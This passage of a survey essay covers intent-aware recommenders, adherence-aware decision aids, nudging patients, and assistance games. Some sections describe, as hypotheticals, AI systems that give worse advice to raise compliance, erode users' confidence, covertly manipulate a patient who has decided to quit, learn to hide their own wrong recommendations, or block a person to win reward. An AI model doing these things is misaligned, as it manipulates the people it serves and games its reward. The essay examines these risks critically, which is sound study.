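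Jannach and Zanker (2024) note in *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* that many services show several lists, each for a different possible intention. Other services try to guess the user's intention. *IntentRec* (Oh and Feng, 2024) describes a model built at Netflix that estimates what a viewer wants from a session, such as a film or a short video, and uses the estimate to predict their next choice. YouTube has tested a similar idea on its live home page.

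### How IS-Rec fills a page

*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) describes YouTube's method and the test. Four of the same researchers later named the method IS-Rec, for "Intent-Structured Whole-Page Recommender System". It is based on the idea that a viewer's intention may be easier to predict than the video they will choose. For example, a viewer may look for something new every Saturday night, even if nobody could guess which video they will pick.

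The main test distinguished between viewers who would rather watch a channel they have never seen (exploration intent) and those who would rather watch one they know (familiarity intent). A neural network estimates the probability of each intent from the viewer's past behaviour, the current session, the time of day and the day of the week. To train it, YouTube labelled each visit by what the viewer watched instead of asking what they wanted. A viewer who chose a video from a new channel counted as having wanted to explore.

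The existing system had already drawn up a shortlist and given each video a quality score, s. IS-Rec puts at the top the video with the largest value of

s × (Σ P(intention) × P(viewer enjoys the video | intention))^γ

The sum runs over the possible intentions, and γ sets how much they count. To fill second place, the algorithm treats the first video as rejected and lowers the probability of the intention that video served. Suppose it starts with 0.6 for exploration and 0.4 for familiarity, and picks a video from a new channel that an exploring viewer would enjoy half the time and a viewer who wants something familiar would certainly reject. The total probability of rejection is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the probability of exploration falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. (The paper's simplified formulas cancel out at this step, so this example applies Bayes' rule directly.) A familiar channel now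 has a better chance of second place, and the finished page covers both intentions.

In the main test, γ was only 0.02. At that value, a video that fits the viewer's likely intentions ten times better than an otherwise equal one scores about 5% higher (10^0.02 ≈ 1.05). The predicted intention therefore mainly affects the ranking of videos of similar quality, rather than determining the whole page.

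### The live test

YouTube showed some users its normal home page and others a page with the IS-Rec step added. The normal page already included methods for adding variety and new channels. The company calls the test period long term but does not disclose its length. The researchers also tried two other sets of intentions.

| Intention the system predicted | Daily active users | "Overall user enjoyment" | Other changes |
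|---|---|---|---|
| New or familiar channel | +0.05% | +0.09% | More repeat visits to newly found channels |
| Which particular channel | +0.05% | Not reported | +0.56% viewing of new channels |
| Long or short video | Not reported | +0.06% | +0.59% viewing from the home page |

An increase of 0.05% is one extra daily user for every 2,000. That is a lot for YouTube, where daily use has nearly stopped growing. *Beyond Black-Box*, by Wang, Banerjee and colleagues, reports the same two headline figures, and its abstract values the gain at about $32.5 million a year in advertising. "Overall user enjoyment" is harder to interpret because it combines time spent, survey answers and checks on content quality in proportions that YouTube keeps secret. An outsider cannot tell whether people liked their visits more or just stayed longer.

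For viewers at about the 80th percentile of predicted exploration, IS-Rec showed roughly as many videos from new channels as the normal page did, but they watched about 4% more of them, apparently because it had picked better ones. As the researchers raised γ from 0.005 to 0.04, variety rose and relevance fell steadily, while the gain in daily users peaked near 0.02.

None of this shows that the system can identify why people came. The model scores a visit that ended with a new channel higher than one that did not 73% of the time, but that only tests how well it predicts what people watched. Someone who picks an unknown plumber's video to fix a dripping tap counts as exploring, even if they weren't looking for anything new. *Beyond Black-Box* defines intent as a consumer's "dynamic receptiveness to subsets of content", which is closer to a passing taste than to a purpose. Some of the taste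 the model measures is lasting, since in a sample of ten users each person's daily average stayed fairly steady, even though the estimates rose and fell during the day.

The labels also depend on what the page offered. A viewer who sees mostly new channels is more likely to watch one, and the system then records that the viewer wanted to explore. YouTube retrained the model on these records every six hours, which creates the same feedback loop as in the spreadsheet example, and the paper describes no correction for it.

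### Published models that older ones beat

Academic researchers have mostly used a different approach. Their neural networks contain components meant to represent "latent" intents, which the network learns without anyone naming them in advance. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) checked whether such models work as well as their inventors reported in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*.

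The team found 88 articles and kept the 13 that were recent, proposed a model of the right kind, and had appeared in leading outlets. They got the code running for five. Two of those models gave results close to the published ones, a third roughly matched them with settings that other researchers had found, and the other two did not match. They then compared all five with six older, simpler methods, which they had tuned carefully. Each new model was less accurate than at least one older method.

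One model, KGIN, took about 33 hours to train on data from a fashion retailer. In a test that hid some of each shopper's choices, KGIN's top 20 suggestions included 10.2% of the hidden items. A decade-old method that suggests items similar to past choices took less than three minutes to prepare and found 12.2%. KGIN had looked much stronger on music data, but the test data there overlapped with the training data for 17,290 of 23,566 users.

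Shehzad and colleagues mainly blame unfair comparisons. Several of the original papers fixed an important setting of the rival models at a single value instead of searching for the best one. One model, which aimed for more than accuracy, recommended a wider range of items than most of the older methods but made many fewer correct suggestions.

Most of this criticism does not apply to IS-Rec. The study covered no system with intentions named in advance, and accuracy on old data is a poor guide to how a recommender will do with live users. Jannach and Zanker also cite a field test in online retail, in which purchase rates rose markedly when the system changed strategy to suit the shopper's assumed intention. Inferring users' purposes is therefore best supported where designers chose a few plausible ones and tested them on real users. But nobody outside YouTube can rerun its test, whereas outsiders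 can check an academic model if its authors share working code, as they did for five of the 13.

### What a click leaves out

A feed could predict every click correctly and still serve people badly. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Inversion Problem* that designers often train a system to predict one thing while hoping for another. They train a feed to predict clicks and hope it has found preferences, but the two differ when people click without thinking. A hospital that trains a system on radiologists' diagnoses has the same problem, because it wants the judgements they would reach on reflection, and tired experts make systematic errors.

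Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a "smart" pantry that restocks the kitchen based on what its owner eats. If the owner eats crisps whenever they are in the house but wishes there were none, a pantry that accurately predicts what the owner will eat will keep buying them. This happens even though the maker sells the pantry like any other appliance and doesn't profit from overeating.

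They propose inferring the mental state behind the behaviour, including whether a choice was impulsive or considered. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023), by the same four researchers and three others, argues that the failure "is not technological", since current algorithms are already accurate at what they do, and that designers also need to use psychology. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone can't show which mental state produced it, so designers must supply assumptions or find other evidence.

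Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, shows how little one piece of behaviour reveals about what a user wants. A man scrolls past one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more. The second video may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two, prefers the first, or thinks both are a waste of time. He may have hated it, or his wife may have started talking to him and he watched nothing. A feed that relies on viewing time will show him more videos like the second in all six cases.

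Brown, a philosopher, explains the conflict through second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. In Brown's view, feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires. He quotes a simplified ranking formula that gives a predicted like 1 point, a comment 3 and a share 10. All else being equal, an infuriating post that 4% of viewers will comment on and 2% will share scores 0.32 points, while a pleasant post that 25% will like scores 0.25.

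The formula also subtracts points for clickbait and low-quality news, and Brown accepts that no real platform ranks by engagement alone. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) adds that the company uses some predictions based on user surveys. So "by design" is a little too strong, though survey answers from some users are still only a weak guide to what a particular user wants on a given evening.

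People argue about ranking by engagement more often than they directly compare it with what users say they want. In the best-known comparison, an audit of Twitter called *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues asked users about tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them and about the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The ranking favoured angry tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking by stated preference reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what their own side thinks.

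Other evidence comes from a phone-use experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, cited by Brown, in which people could set screen-time limits that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many people evidently want to use their phones less than they do. The experiment does not show which videos they would rather have seen during their remaining screen time.

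Stated wishes can also be unreliable. Someone who asks for documentaries may be describing the person they would like to be, and may be better off with a comedy after a long day. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, suggest that algorithms could act as "thought partners" that help people work out what they want, instead of treating their clicks or first answers as final.

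### Users who train the feed

Some people skip a video they would enjoy because they know the feed learns from their clicks and they don't want more like it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites surveys in which users reported adapting their choices to the algorithm in this way.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out the burden this places on the user. In his model, a person decides rationally whether to start something, but impulse determines how long they continue. One example is a music fan who wants calm songs while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Her music service tries to maximise listening time. Suppose she listens for 30 minutes on average when she starts on the singer and 10 minutes when she starts on calm music. If she always accepts calm music,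 the service will offer the singer unless she turns down more than two-thirds of those offers, which brings the average listening time per offer below 10 minutes.

Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only if her horizon is long enough. Otherwise she does better by giving in, and the service ends up steering her. The necessary horizon can be long, but a small signal that takes effort to send shortens it considerably. The signal could be an extra button that takes effort to press and has no other benefit, because pressing it shows that she is serious.

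Shirali assumes that the service knows how each type of user behaves, so it interprets refusals correctly. A service that assumed every skip reflected the listener's taste would misjudge some users. Suppose half of all listeners are fans of a singer, and the service expects fans to skip her songs 20% of the time and everyone else 80%. After one skip, it lowers the probability that the listener is a fan from 0.5 to 0.2. But if fans at work are skipping two-thirds of her songs to train the service, the correct probability is 0.45, so the skip is only weak evidence. The fan gets her calm afternoon, but in the evening, when she wants to hear the singer, the service has her recorded as someone who dislikes the singer.

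Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model a more defensive user, who clicks less often each time she notices that her opinions have drifted too far. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions stay far enough from her original view, her probability of clicking falls towards zero. In a system that counted only clicks, her caution could easily look like a lack of interest.

Training a system by faking preferences is also slow. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies people who might fake a profile to get a bigger subsidy, for example for taking public transport. In earlier models, people could simply declare a false profile. In this one, they must repeatedly choose against their own preferences until the authority believes the profile. The most they can gain shrinks as the profiles become harder to tell apart. Part of this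 reasoning also applies to feeds. When a system learns slowly from behaviour, users can't easily deceive it, but honest users can't easily correct it either.

### Asking people what they want

A feed could instead let people say directly why they came. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are good and the person no longer has a reason to read about the illness, but the feed keeps showing posts about it.

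On 13 October 2026, Meta introduced controls that let Facebook users add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. A language model interprets what they write. Someone could ask to keep their local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos, which would be hard to do with a menu. Instagram offers a list of topics to edit, but according to Social Media Today the list starts with topics the system has inferred from activity in the app, so users correct its guesses before they say what they want.

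A user's later behaviour can conflict with their request. The person who asked to see no more about the illness may open an article on it a week later, out of habit or because a headline frightened them. The table shows how the platforms' controls and the EU's rules handle such conflicts, based mainly on Trattner's account. The duration for Threads, Meta's text-based network, comes from PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms.

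| Control or rule | What it offers or requires | If later clicks conflict with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's controls, October 2026 | Requests in the user's own words, which can change recommendations within the session | Meta combines the request with its existing signals |
| "Dear Algo" on Threads | Requests in a public post | The request expires after three days in any case |
| Instagram's reset | A fresh start for recommendations | Later activity personalises them again |
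| DSA, Article 27 | Platforms must explain the main factors behind recommendations and how users can influence them; if there are several ranking options, users must be able to reach the choice directly | No rule on which should prevail |
| DSA, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender | Past clicks do not personalise that option |
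| EU guidelines on minors, 2025 | Voluntary advice to offer complete, permanent resets and feedback that works quickly and directly | The feedback should have a lasting effect |

Article 38 avoids the conflict by removing the inference, which also removes any help the inference gave. The guidelines on minors are voluntary, but the European Commission considers them when judging whether platforms meet the DSA's duties to protect children. The guidelines are also the only rules in the table that address how long feedback should last. Neither DSA article gives adults a general right to a full reset.

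Facebook treats a user's request as one more piece of evidence. Trattner objects that users then can't know when the request will stop working. He proposes that a pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while a milder "show less" could still adapt to behaviour. This seems right for the illness example. The system can't tell whether the later click was a lapse or a change of mind, and a fixed pause lets the person decide in advance how to treat such a click. Someone who did change their mind would lose little, since they could still search for the subject or cancel the pause.

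Asking users what they want can't fully replace inferring it. Brown cites research finding that many people see no value in using feed controls, though it studied buttons such as "see fewer posts like this", not conversations with a chatbot. People also can't ask for something that hasn't occurred to them. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes, which she probably wouldn't have requested beforehand. He suggests that a feed could state its guess and ask whether the user wants more of that kind, much like the conditional advice that experts in the Lumière study learned to give.

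Trattner also wants auditors to check over time whether an excluded topic comes back early. He sees the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, which includes work on unfair personalisation, as a chance to introduce stronger rules. The Commission was still preparing the act in mid-November 2026.

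## Decision advice fitted to whether people follow it

Skipping a suggested video does a viewer almost no harm, but following half of a treatment plan can leave a patient worse off than following none of it. Designers of decision aids for doctors, shop managers and other professionals therefore try to estimate adherence, the probability that a person follows a piece of advice.

People may not follow the advice they are given, sometimes for good reasons. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a software tool 71% of the time, which cut profitability by about 6%. The overrides lowered profits on products in decline but raised them on products with growing sales, perhaps because the software had little past data on the growing products.

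### When the best decision is bad advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat what a person actually does as a mixture of the advice and the person's usual habit. With adherence θ, a number from 0 to 1,

actual policy = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit

Suppose a doctor usually prescribes Treatment Y, which is worth 4 points to the patient regardless of what follows. Treatment X is newer. It is worth 10 if the doctor changes the dose after a week and −10 if not, and the doctor's habit is to leave doses alone. An aid that controlled every step would choose X and score 10. If the aid can only advise, the doctor changes the dose with probability θ, so X, once started, is worth

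10θ − 10(1 − θ) = 20θ − 10

This is more than 4 only when θ is above 0.7. For a doctor who follows advice 60% of the time, X is the best decision but Y is the best advice.

The doctor may also reject the advice to start X and instead prescribe Y as usual. This leaves the threshold at 0.7 but changes the average result of recommending X to θ(20θ − 10) + 4(1 − θ).

| Adherence θ | Average result of recommending X | Average result of recommending Y |
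|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 1.55 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |

Recommending X does the most harm at an adherence of 0.35, when the doctor starts it fairly often but seldom changes the dose. A doctor who ignores the aid completely does no worse than before. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which advice that assumes full adherence does worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large amount. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) also shows that suggesting the best action for the task can leave people worse off than no help.

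Following advice only partly can help when the advice is flawed and the person's habit happens to correct the flaw, as the merchants' habit did for growing products.

The treatment calculation assumes that the doctor decides separately at each step whether to follow the advice. Suppose instead that half of all doctors follow every step and the other half follow none. Average adherence is still 0.5, but every doctor who starts X also changes the dose, so recommending X gives an average of 7 instead of 2. An aid given only the average can't distinguish these two cases, which call for opposite advice.

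### Estimating adherence and withholding advice

The simplest way to estimate how likely someone is to follow advice is to count how often they have followed it. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) do this in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, updating a running average each time the person follows or rejects a recommendation. If a doctor has followed 6 of 8 recommendations, the estimate is 0.75 and the aid recommends X. If the doctor rejects the next one, the estimate falls to 6 of 9, or 0.67, and the aid recommends Y instead.

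The doctor would have prescribed Y anyway, so the next few prescriptions give no information about adherence. If the aid counts two of them as advice followed, its estimate rises to 8 out of 11, or 0.73, and it goes back to recommending X. This is the same feedback loop as in the spreadsheet example. Faros and colleagues assume that the system has information about the person's habit, so it could exclude prescriptions that match it. But then the estimate would stay at 0.67, and the aid would never get evidence of whether the one refusal was typical.

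*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that makes this kind of trap less likely. The system starts by assuming full adherence, then uses the highest estimate that remains plausible given the evidence. It therefore keeps testing promising advice until it has good evidence that the person won't follow it. In the treatment example, those tests would harm some patients, because some doctors would start X without changing the dose.

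Chen and colleagues also let the system withhold advice, and they can add a fixed penalty for each piece of advice it gives. They prove that, with the penalty, the system advises only when the value of advising now and continuing optimally exceeds the value of giving no further advice by at least the size of the penalty. An expert who performs well gets little advice, and so does a struggling person who rarely accepts any. The penalty spares the second person pointless interruptions, but it also means that someone who badly needs help may get none.

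### A test with pretrial release

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested selective advice on 1,096 online workers. Each worker read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated each defendant's risk of committing another crime or failing to appear in court if released before trial. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew the outcomes.

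Participants first gave their own estimate. In the main condition, a policy then determined whether they saw a risk algorithm's prediction, which they could use to revise their estimate. The policy was trained on 6,250 estimates by 250 earlier participants to show the prediction only when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the participant. Four other groups served as comparisons.

| When participants saw the algorithm's prediction | Linear score | Quadratic score | Adopted it exactly when it differed from their own |
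|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | n/a |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random times | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the trained policy chose | 0.622 | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The linear score is one minus the average error, and the quadratic score is one minus the average squared error, which penalises large mistakes more. The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 on the linear measure and 0.80 on the quadratic, so people with selective advice did better than the algorithm on one measure and worse on the other. The results in the last row required knowing the outcomes, so they show how much a better policy could gain.

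Selective advice also led people to make fewer false alarms but miss more violations than constant advice did. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, participants with selective advice wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to their release terms, compared with 38% for constant advice. They missed 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs needless detention against crimes and missed court dates.

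People who were shown the prediction less often were more likely to follow it. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect. The best evidence comes from the random group, where chance alone determined how often each person saw advice. The correlation between frequency and acceptance was modest, at −0.23. They suspect that people get used to constant advice and stop paying attention, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

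With selective advice, participants' first estimates improved only weakly when measured against the actual outcomes. They were at least as accurate as the algorithm's 62% of the time, compared with 52% for people who never saw its advice. But this measure counts ties as successes, so a person can do well by guessing what the algorithm would predict. The trained policy gave less advice as people's first estimates caught up with the algorithm's, so it may have withdrawn some advice because people had learned to imitate the algorithm rather than to predict outcomes better.

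People who always saw the algorithm's predictions imitated it the most. The algorithm never predicted zero risk, and they almost stopped doing so too. People without advice predicted zero risk 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than their average prediction. People given selective advice did so 11% of the time, so they kept a useful judgement that the algorithm lacked.

### Choosing the kind of help

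An aid can do more than give or withhold an answer. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that chooses among no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, and help on request. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises would better suit a fictional person, for example pilates or running for someone who wants to become more flexible.

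The researchers first gave 142 people varied kinds of help and recorded the results. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring the most reward, to find policies from those records. The reward for each question was

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same principle correctly without help. With λ = 0, the objective counts only accuracy on the current question, and the researchers set that version to optimize only the immediate reward. With λ = 1, it counts only the later test, and they set that version to optimize over a long horizon. Each policy used the person's record so far and their "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

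In the first experiment, with 316 people, the accuracy policy beat a fixed policy of always giving a recommendation and an explanation. Participants with a high need for cognition answered 75% of questions correctly with the accuracy policy, while the AI's recommendations were correct 71% of the time and people working alone were correct 59% of the time. In a second experiment, with 964 people, the accuracy policy again beat that fixed policy, as well as a policy that gave only explanations and one that chose help at random.

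These gains probably overstate what a working aid could achieve. The system's description of each question included whether the AI's recommendation was correct, so the accuracy policy could learn to hide the wrong ones. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Harvard's engineering school said in a press release that the method improved performance "more than any other type of AI support that's used today", but a comparison with three simple alternatives doesn't support so broad a claim.

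Improving people's skill was harder. In the first experiment, the learning policy led to better unaided scores than the accuracy policy among people with a low need for cognition, but not among the others, and it did no better than always giving the answer. In the second experiment, its advantage over the accuracy policy disappeared. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal and the lack of any kind of help that reliably teaches. For example, the learning policy relied heavily on explanations without recommendations for the group that improved, yet people who saw them were also more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

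### Accuracy now or skill later

Buçinca and colleagues count a correct answer without help as evidence of learning, but a person can learn something from an aid without getting better at the task. Noti and Chen's participants learned what the algorithm tended to predict, but their own estimates hardly improved. Immediate accuracy, learning and later performance without help are therefore separate objectives, and an aid can achieve one but not another.

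Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model the conflict between helping people decide well now and helping them learn. Their algorithm chooses which facts a person considers. For example, a doctor may give too little weight to a blood test that is the best guide to a disease. If the algorithm shows her the blood test, she will make worse decisions until she learns its value. If it shows her a weaker test that she already understands, she will do better at first but never learn to use the blood test. The longer the algorithm's time horizon and the faster the person learns, the more often it should choose the more informative test.

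*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) adds that an aid should start by varying the tests it recommends, and keep doing so for longer when their results are correlated. It proves that an aid that varies them too little can do arbitrarily worse than one that varies them enough. An aid that always recommends the tests that work best now may therefore be less accurate and teach its user less.

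*Narrowing Action Choices with AI* (2025) describes a system that instead limits the actions a person can choose from. In a wildfire-fighting game with 1,600 participants, players with this support did about 30% better than players without it and slightly better than the AI agent the system used. People can't choose an action the system has removed, so adherence matters much less, but they give up some control. The supported players' scores were measured with the support in place, so they don't show how well those players would do without it.

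### Acting on a person's patience

These systems all change what a person sees, but Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, propose changing how the person weighs the options. Their main example is physical therapy, where each session is unpleasant and the benefit comes much later. They model the patient as planning rationally but discounting the future too heavily, or finding the exercises too burdensome, to reach her own stated goal.

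Suppose a patient is five sessions from a recovered shoulder, which is worth 10 to her. Each session costs her 1, every session brings certain progress, and giving up is worth nothing. If she multiplies the value of anything one session away by a factor γ, carrying on is worth

10γ⁵ − (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)

The total is −1.6 with γ = 0.5, so she gives up, but +1.8 with γ = 0.9, so she continues. The system could raise γ for a while by guiding her to imagine her recovery as if it were happening now. It could also lower the burden with badges, encouraging messages or cash. At γ = 0.5, cutting the burden of each session from 1 to 0.1 brings the total just above zero.

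The system gains points when the patient reaches the goal, loses points if she quits, and loses a few each time it intervenes. It has to infer from her behaviour whether impatience or burden is the problem, because the best plan depends on both. For one simulated patient who was very impatient and found the exercises mildly unpleasant, the best plan was to lower the burden early and stop intervening just before the goal. For an equally impatient patient who found them very unpleasant, the best plan was to do nothing until she was one step from the goal and then work on her patience. A patient like that would probably quit long before any help came. Nofshin and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, so how real patients would respond is unknown.

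These interventions look most like help when the goal is the patient's own and she knows what the system is doing. People often want help resisting their own impatience, like the phone users who set themselves strict screen-time limits. A patient who opens an app to do an imagination exercise is in much the same position.

The difficult case is a patient who changes her mind. She may decide she would rather have a stiff shoulder than do two more months of painful exercises, but her skipped sessions will look just like impatience. In the model, parameters that keep a person from her stated goal are "maladapted", and the system always incurs a penalty when she quits. The system would therefore treat her considered decision as a fault to correct. Secretly trying to make her more patient at that point, or continuing after she had asked to stop, would be manipulation even though the goal was once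 hers. Designers could reduce the risk by telling her about each intervention, letting her revise the goal, and removing the penalty when she confirms that she wants to quit.

The model also assumes that the effect of each intervention wears off by the next step. If the effect lasted, the patient's later approval would be weaker evidence that the system had helped her, because she would be judging the system after it had made her more patient.

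### What a system gains from compliance

Chen and colleagues prove that the best result a system can achieve never falls when a person's adherence rises. In the treatment example, the best result is 4 points for a doctor with an adherence of 0.7 and 7.6 for one with an adherence of 0.9. An aid rewarded for patients' health would therefore gain 3.6 points per patient by raising the first doctor's adherence to 0.9. It cannot do this in their model, which treats adherence as fixed.

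*A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) uses a model in which an AI could give worse advice now so that the person follows more of its advice later. Each recommendation can change the person's internal state, including their openness to the AI's suggestions, and the system maximises its total reward over many steps. Suppose that giving a doctor easy, agreeable advice on five patients would raise the doctor's adherence from 0.6 to 0.9 but lose one point of reward per patient. A system that considered only the immediate reward would never give that advice, but one with a long horizon would, because the higher adherence would recover the five points within two more patients.

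Some ways of getting people to follow advice more often are harmless. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a trial in which Alibaba changed its box-size recommendations for orders where warehouse workers seemed likely to overrule them. Workers rejected 19% fewer recommendations and packed faster, because the advice fitted the work better.

Compliance is more worrying when people trust bad advice as well as good. In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, people who trusted the AI more also tended to accept more of its mistakes, though the link was weaker among those with a high need for cognition. A system could also gain if people lost confidence in their own judgement and so followed more of its advice. Rewarding the system for how accurate people are with its help does nothing to discourage this. Rewarding it for how well they later perform without help removes much of the incentive,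 since they then have no advice to follow.

None of these studies has observed a system learning to make people more compliant to increase its reward, and the experiments with people offered little reward for doing so. Noti and Chen trained their policy to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate, with no reward for acceptance. Buçinca and colleagues' accuracy policy considered only immediate reward, and their learning policy was rewarded based on unaided tests. But the scarcity effect suggests that a system could raise acceptance just by advising less often. A direct test would reward a system for aided accuracy over many sessions with the same people and measure whether they became more likely to accept its wrong advice as well.

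## Home and game helpers that estimate goals and abilities

Knowing what a person can do alone matters more for a household robot than for a decision aid, because the robot can do the task itself rather than only advise. If it takes over a task she could have done, it may annoy her and deprive her of practice. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that estimates both what a person is trying to do and what she is able to do, and is meant to help only with the step that blocks her.

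### Helping with the step that blocks someone

The robot shares a kitchen with a simulated person in AI2-THOR, a 3D simulator of household rooms. The person makes breakfast, makes coffee or puts things away, and each task is a series of goals, such as opening the microwave and putting a potato in it. Six numbers describe her abilities: how high she can reach, how much she can lift, and how well she can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. In every test, one of these numbers was too low for her to finish the task alone.

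One module looks at the last five observations and estimates her current goal and her capabilities. The researchers trained it on about 60,000 short simulated episodes labelled with the true answers, and report 83.6% accuracy. The other module uses these estimates to choose the robot's next action. It learned by trial and error from this reward function:

- plus 20 when the robot completes one of the person's goals
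- minus 30 if she could have completed that goal herself
- minus 20 if the task is unfinished at the end
- a small charge for every step

Needless help therefore scores 20 − 30 = −10. Let p be the probability that she cannot manage a step alone. Ignoring the last two penalties, helping is worthwhile when 20p exceeds 10(1 − p), so when p is above one-third. Lumière's threshold for interrupting someone worked the same way.

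| Helper | Tasks finished | Share of needed help given |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5, given a description of the scene | 35% | 38% |
| Robot without the capability estimate, no penalty for needless help | 37% | 38% |
| Robot with the capability estimate, no penalty | 42% | 41% |
| The same robot, trained for longer without the penalty | 49% | 50% |
| The same robot, trained for longer with the penalty (the full system) | 48% | 51% |
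| Search algorithm told the person's true goal | 59% | 68% |

Estimating capability raised the share of tasks finished by about 4.5 percentage points. The penalty had to be introduced late in training. A robot that faced it from the start finished only 18% of tasks, perhaps because doing nothing was safer than practising how to help. The penalty should raise the score for how much of the robot's help was necessary, and that score rose from 0.455 to 0.498. But the increase is hard to interpret, because the reported score exceeds the share of tasks finished, which should be impossible under the paper's formula.

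The simulated person always wants the task done, and the robot can see when one of her actions fails. A real person who can't open the microwave may stop trying and eat her potato cold. Like the app that wrongly inferred dislike of a recipe the woman couldn't make, the robot could take this as lack of interest and never offer to open the door. It could also make the opposite mistake and keep heating food for someone who likes it cold. Cao and colleagues tested neither case. Asking the person would resolve the uncertainty, but their robot can only wait, pick things up, put them down, open or close them, and switch them on or off.

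### A game in which only the person knows the score

An assistance game gives the helper a reason to ask. In the version set out by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, a person and a helper act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it rewards. Both try to maximize

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s, h, a; θ)]

Here s is the state at step t, h is the person's action, a is the helper's action, and θ is what the person wants. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and E is the expected value. The person's choices can depend on θ, but the helper has to choose based on both their past actions.

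Suppose a helper is 60% sure that the person building a house wants a window in a certain spot. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so placing it now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If asking loses 0.1 points and always gets a true answer, asking first is worth 0.9. At 97% certainty, placing the block immediately is worth 0.94, which is more than asking, so the helper should go ahead. If the person objects, the helper has a reason to stop, because the objection is evidence about what the person wants. The helper has reason to defer only while it is uncertain, so one that is wrongly certain will neither ask nor stop.

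Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, has argued that assistance games could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. He and his coauthors contrast the approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters can be fooled, so that method can reward deception, and rating answers one at a time discourages clarifying questions. In an assistance game, fooling the person doesn't raise the AI's score, because the score depends on what she wants and not on what she says about the result. This advantage holds only if designers can score the result against her true goal during training.

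### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues made one with more than 10^400, in which the helper assists someone building a house in the video game Minecraft. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house that the helper can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

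A standard learning method failed because most of the blocks the helper placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the helper only for its own blocks worked slightly better, but the researchers warn that such a helper could earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

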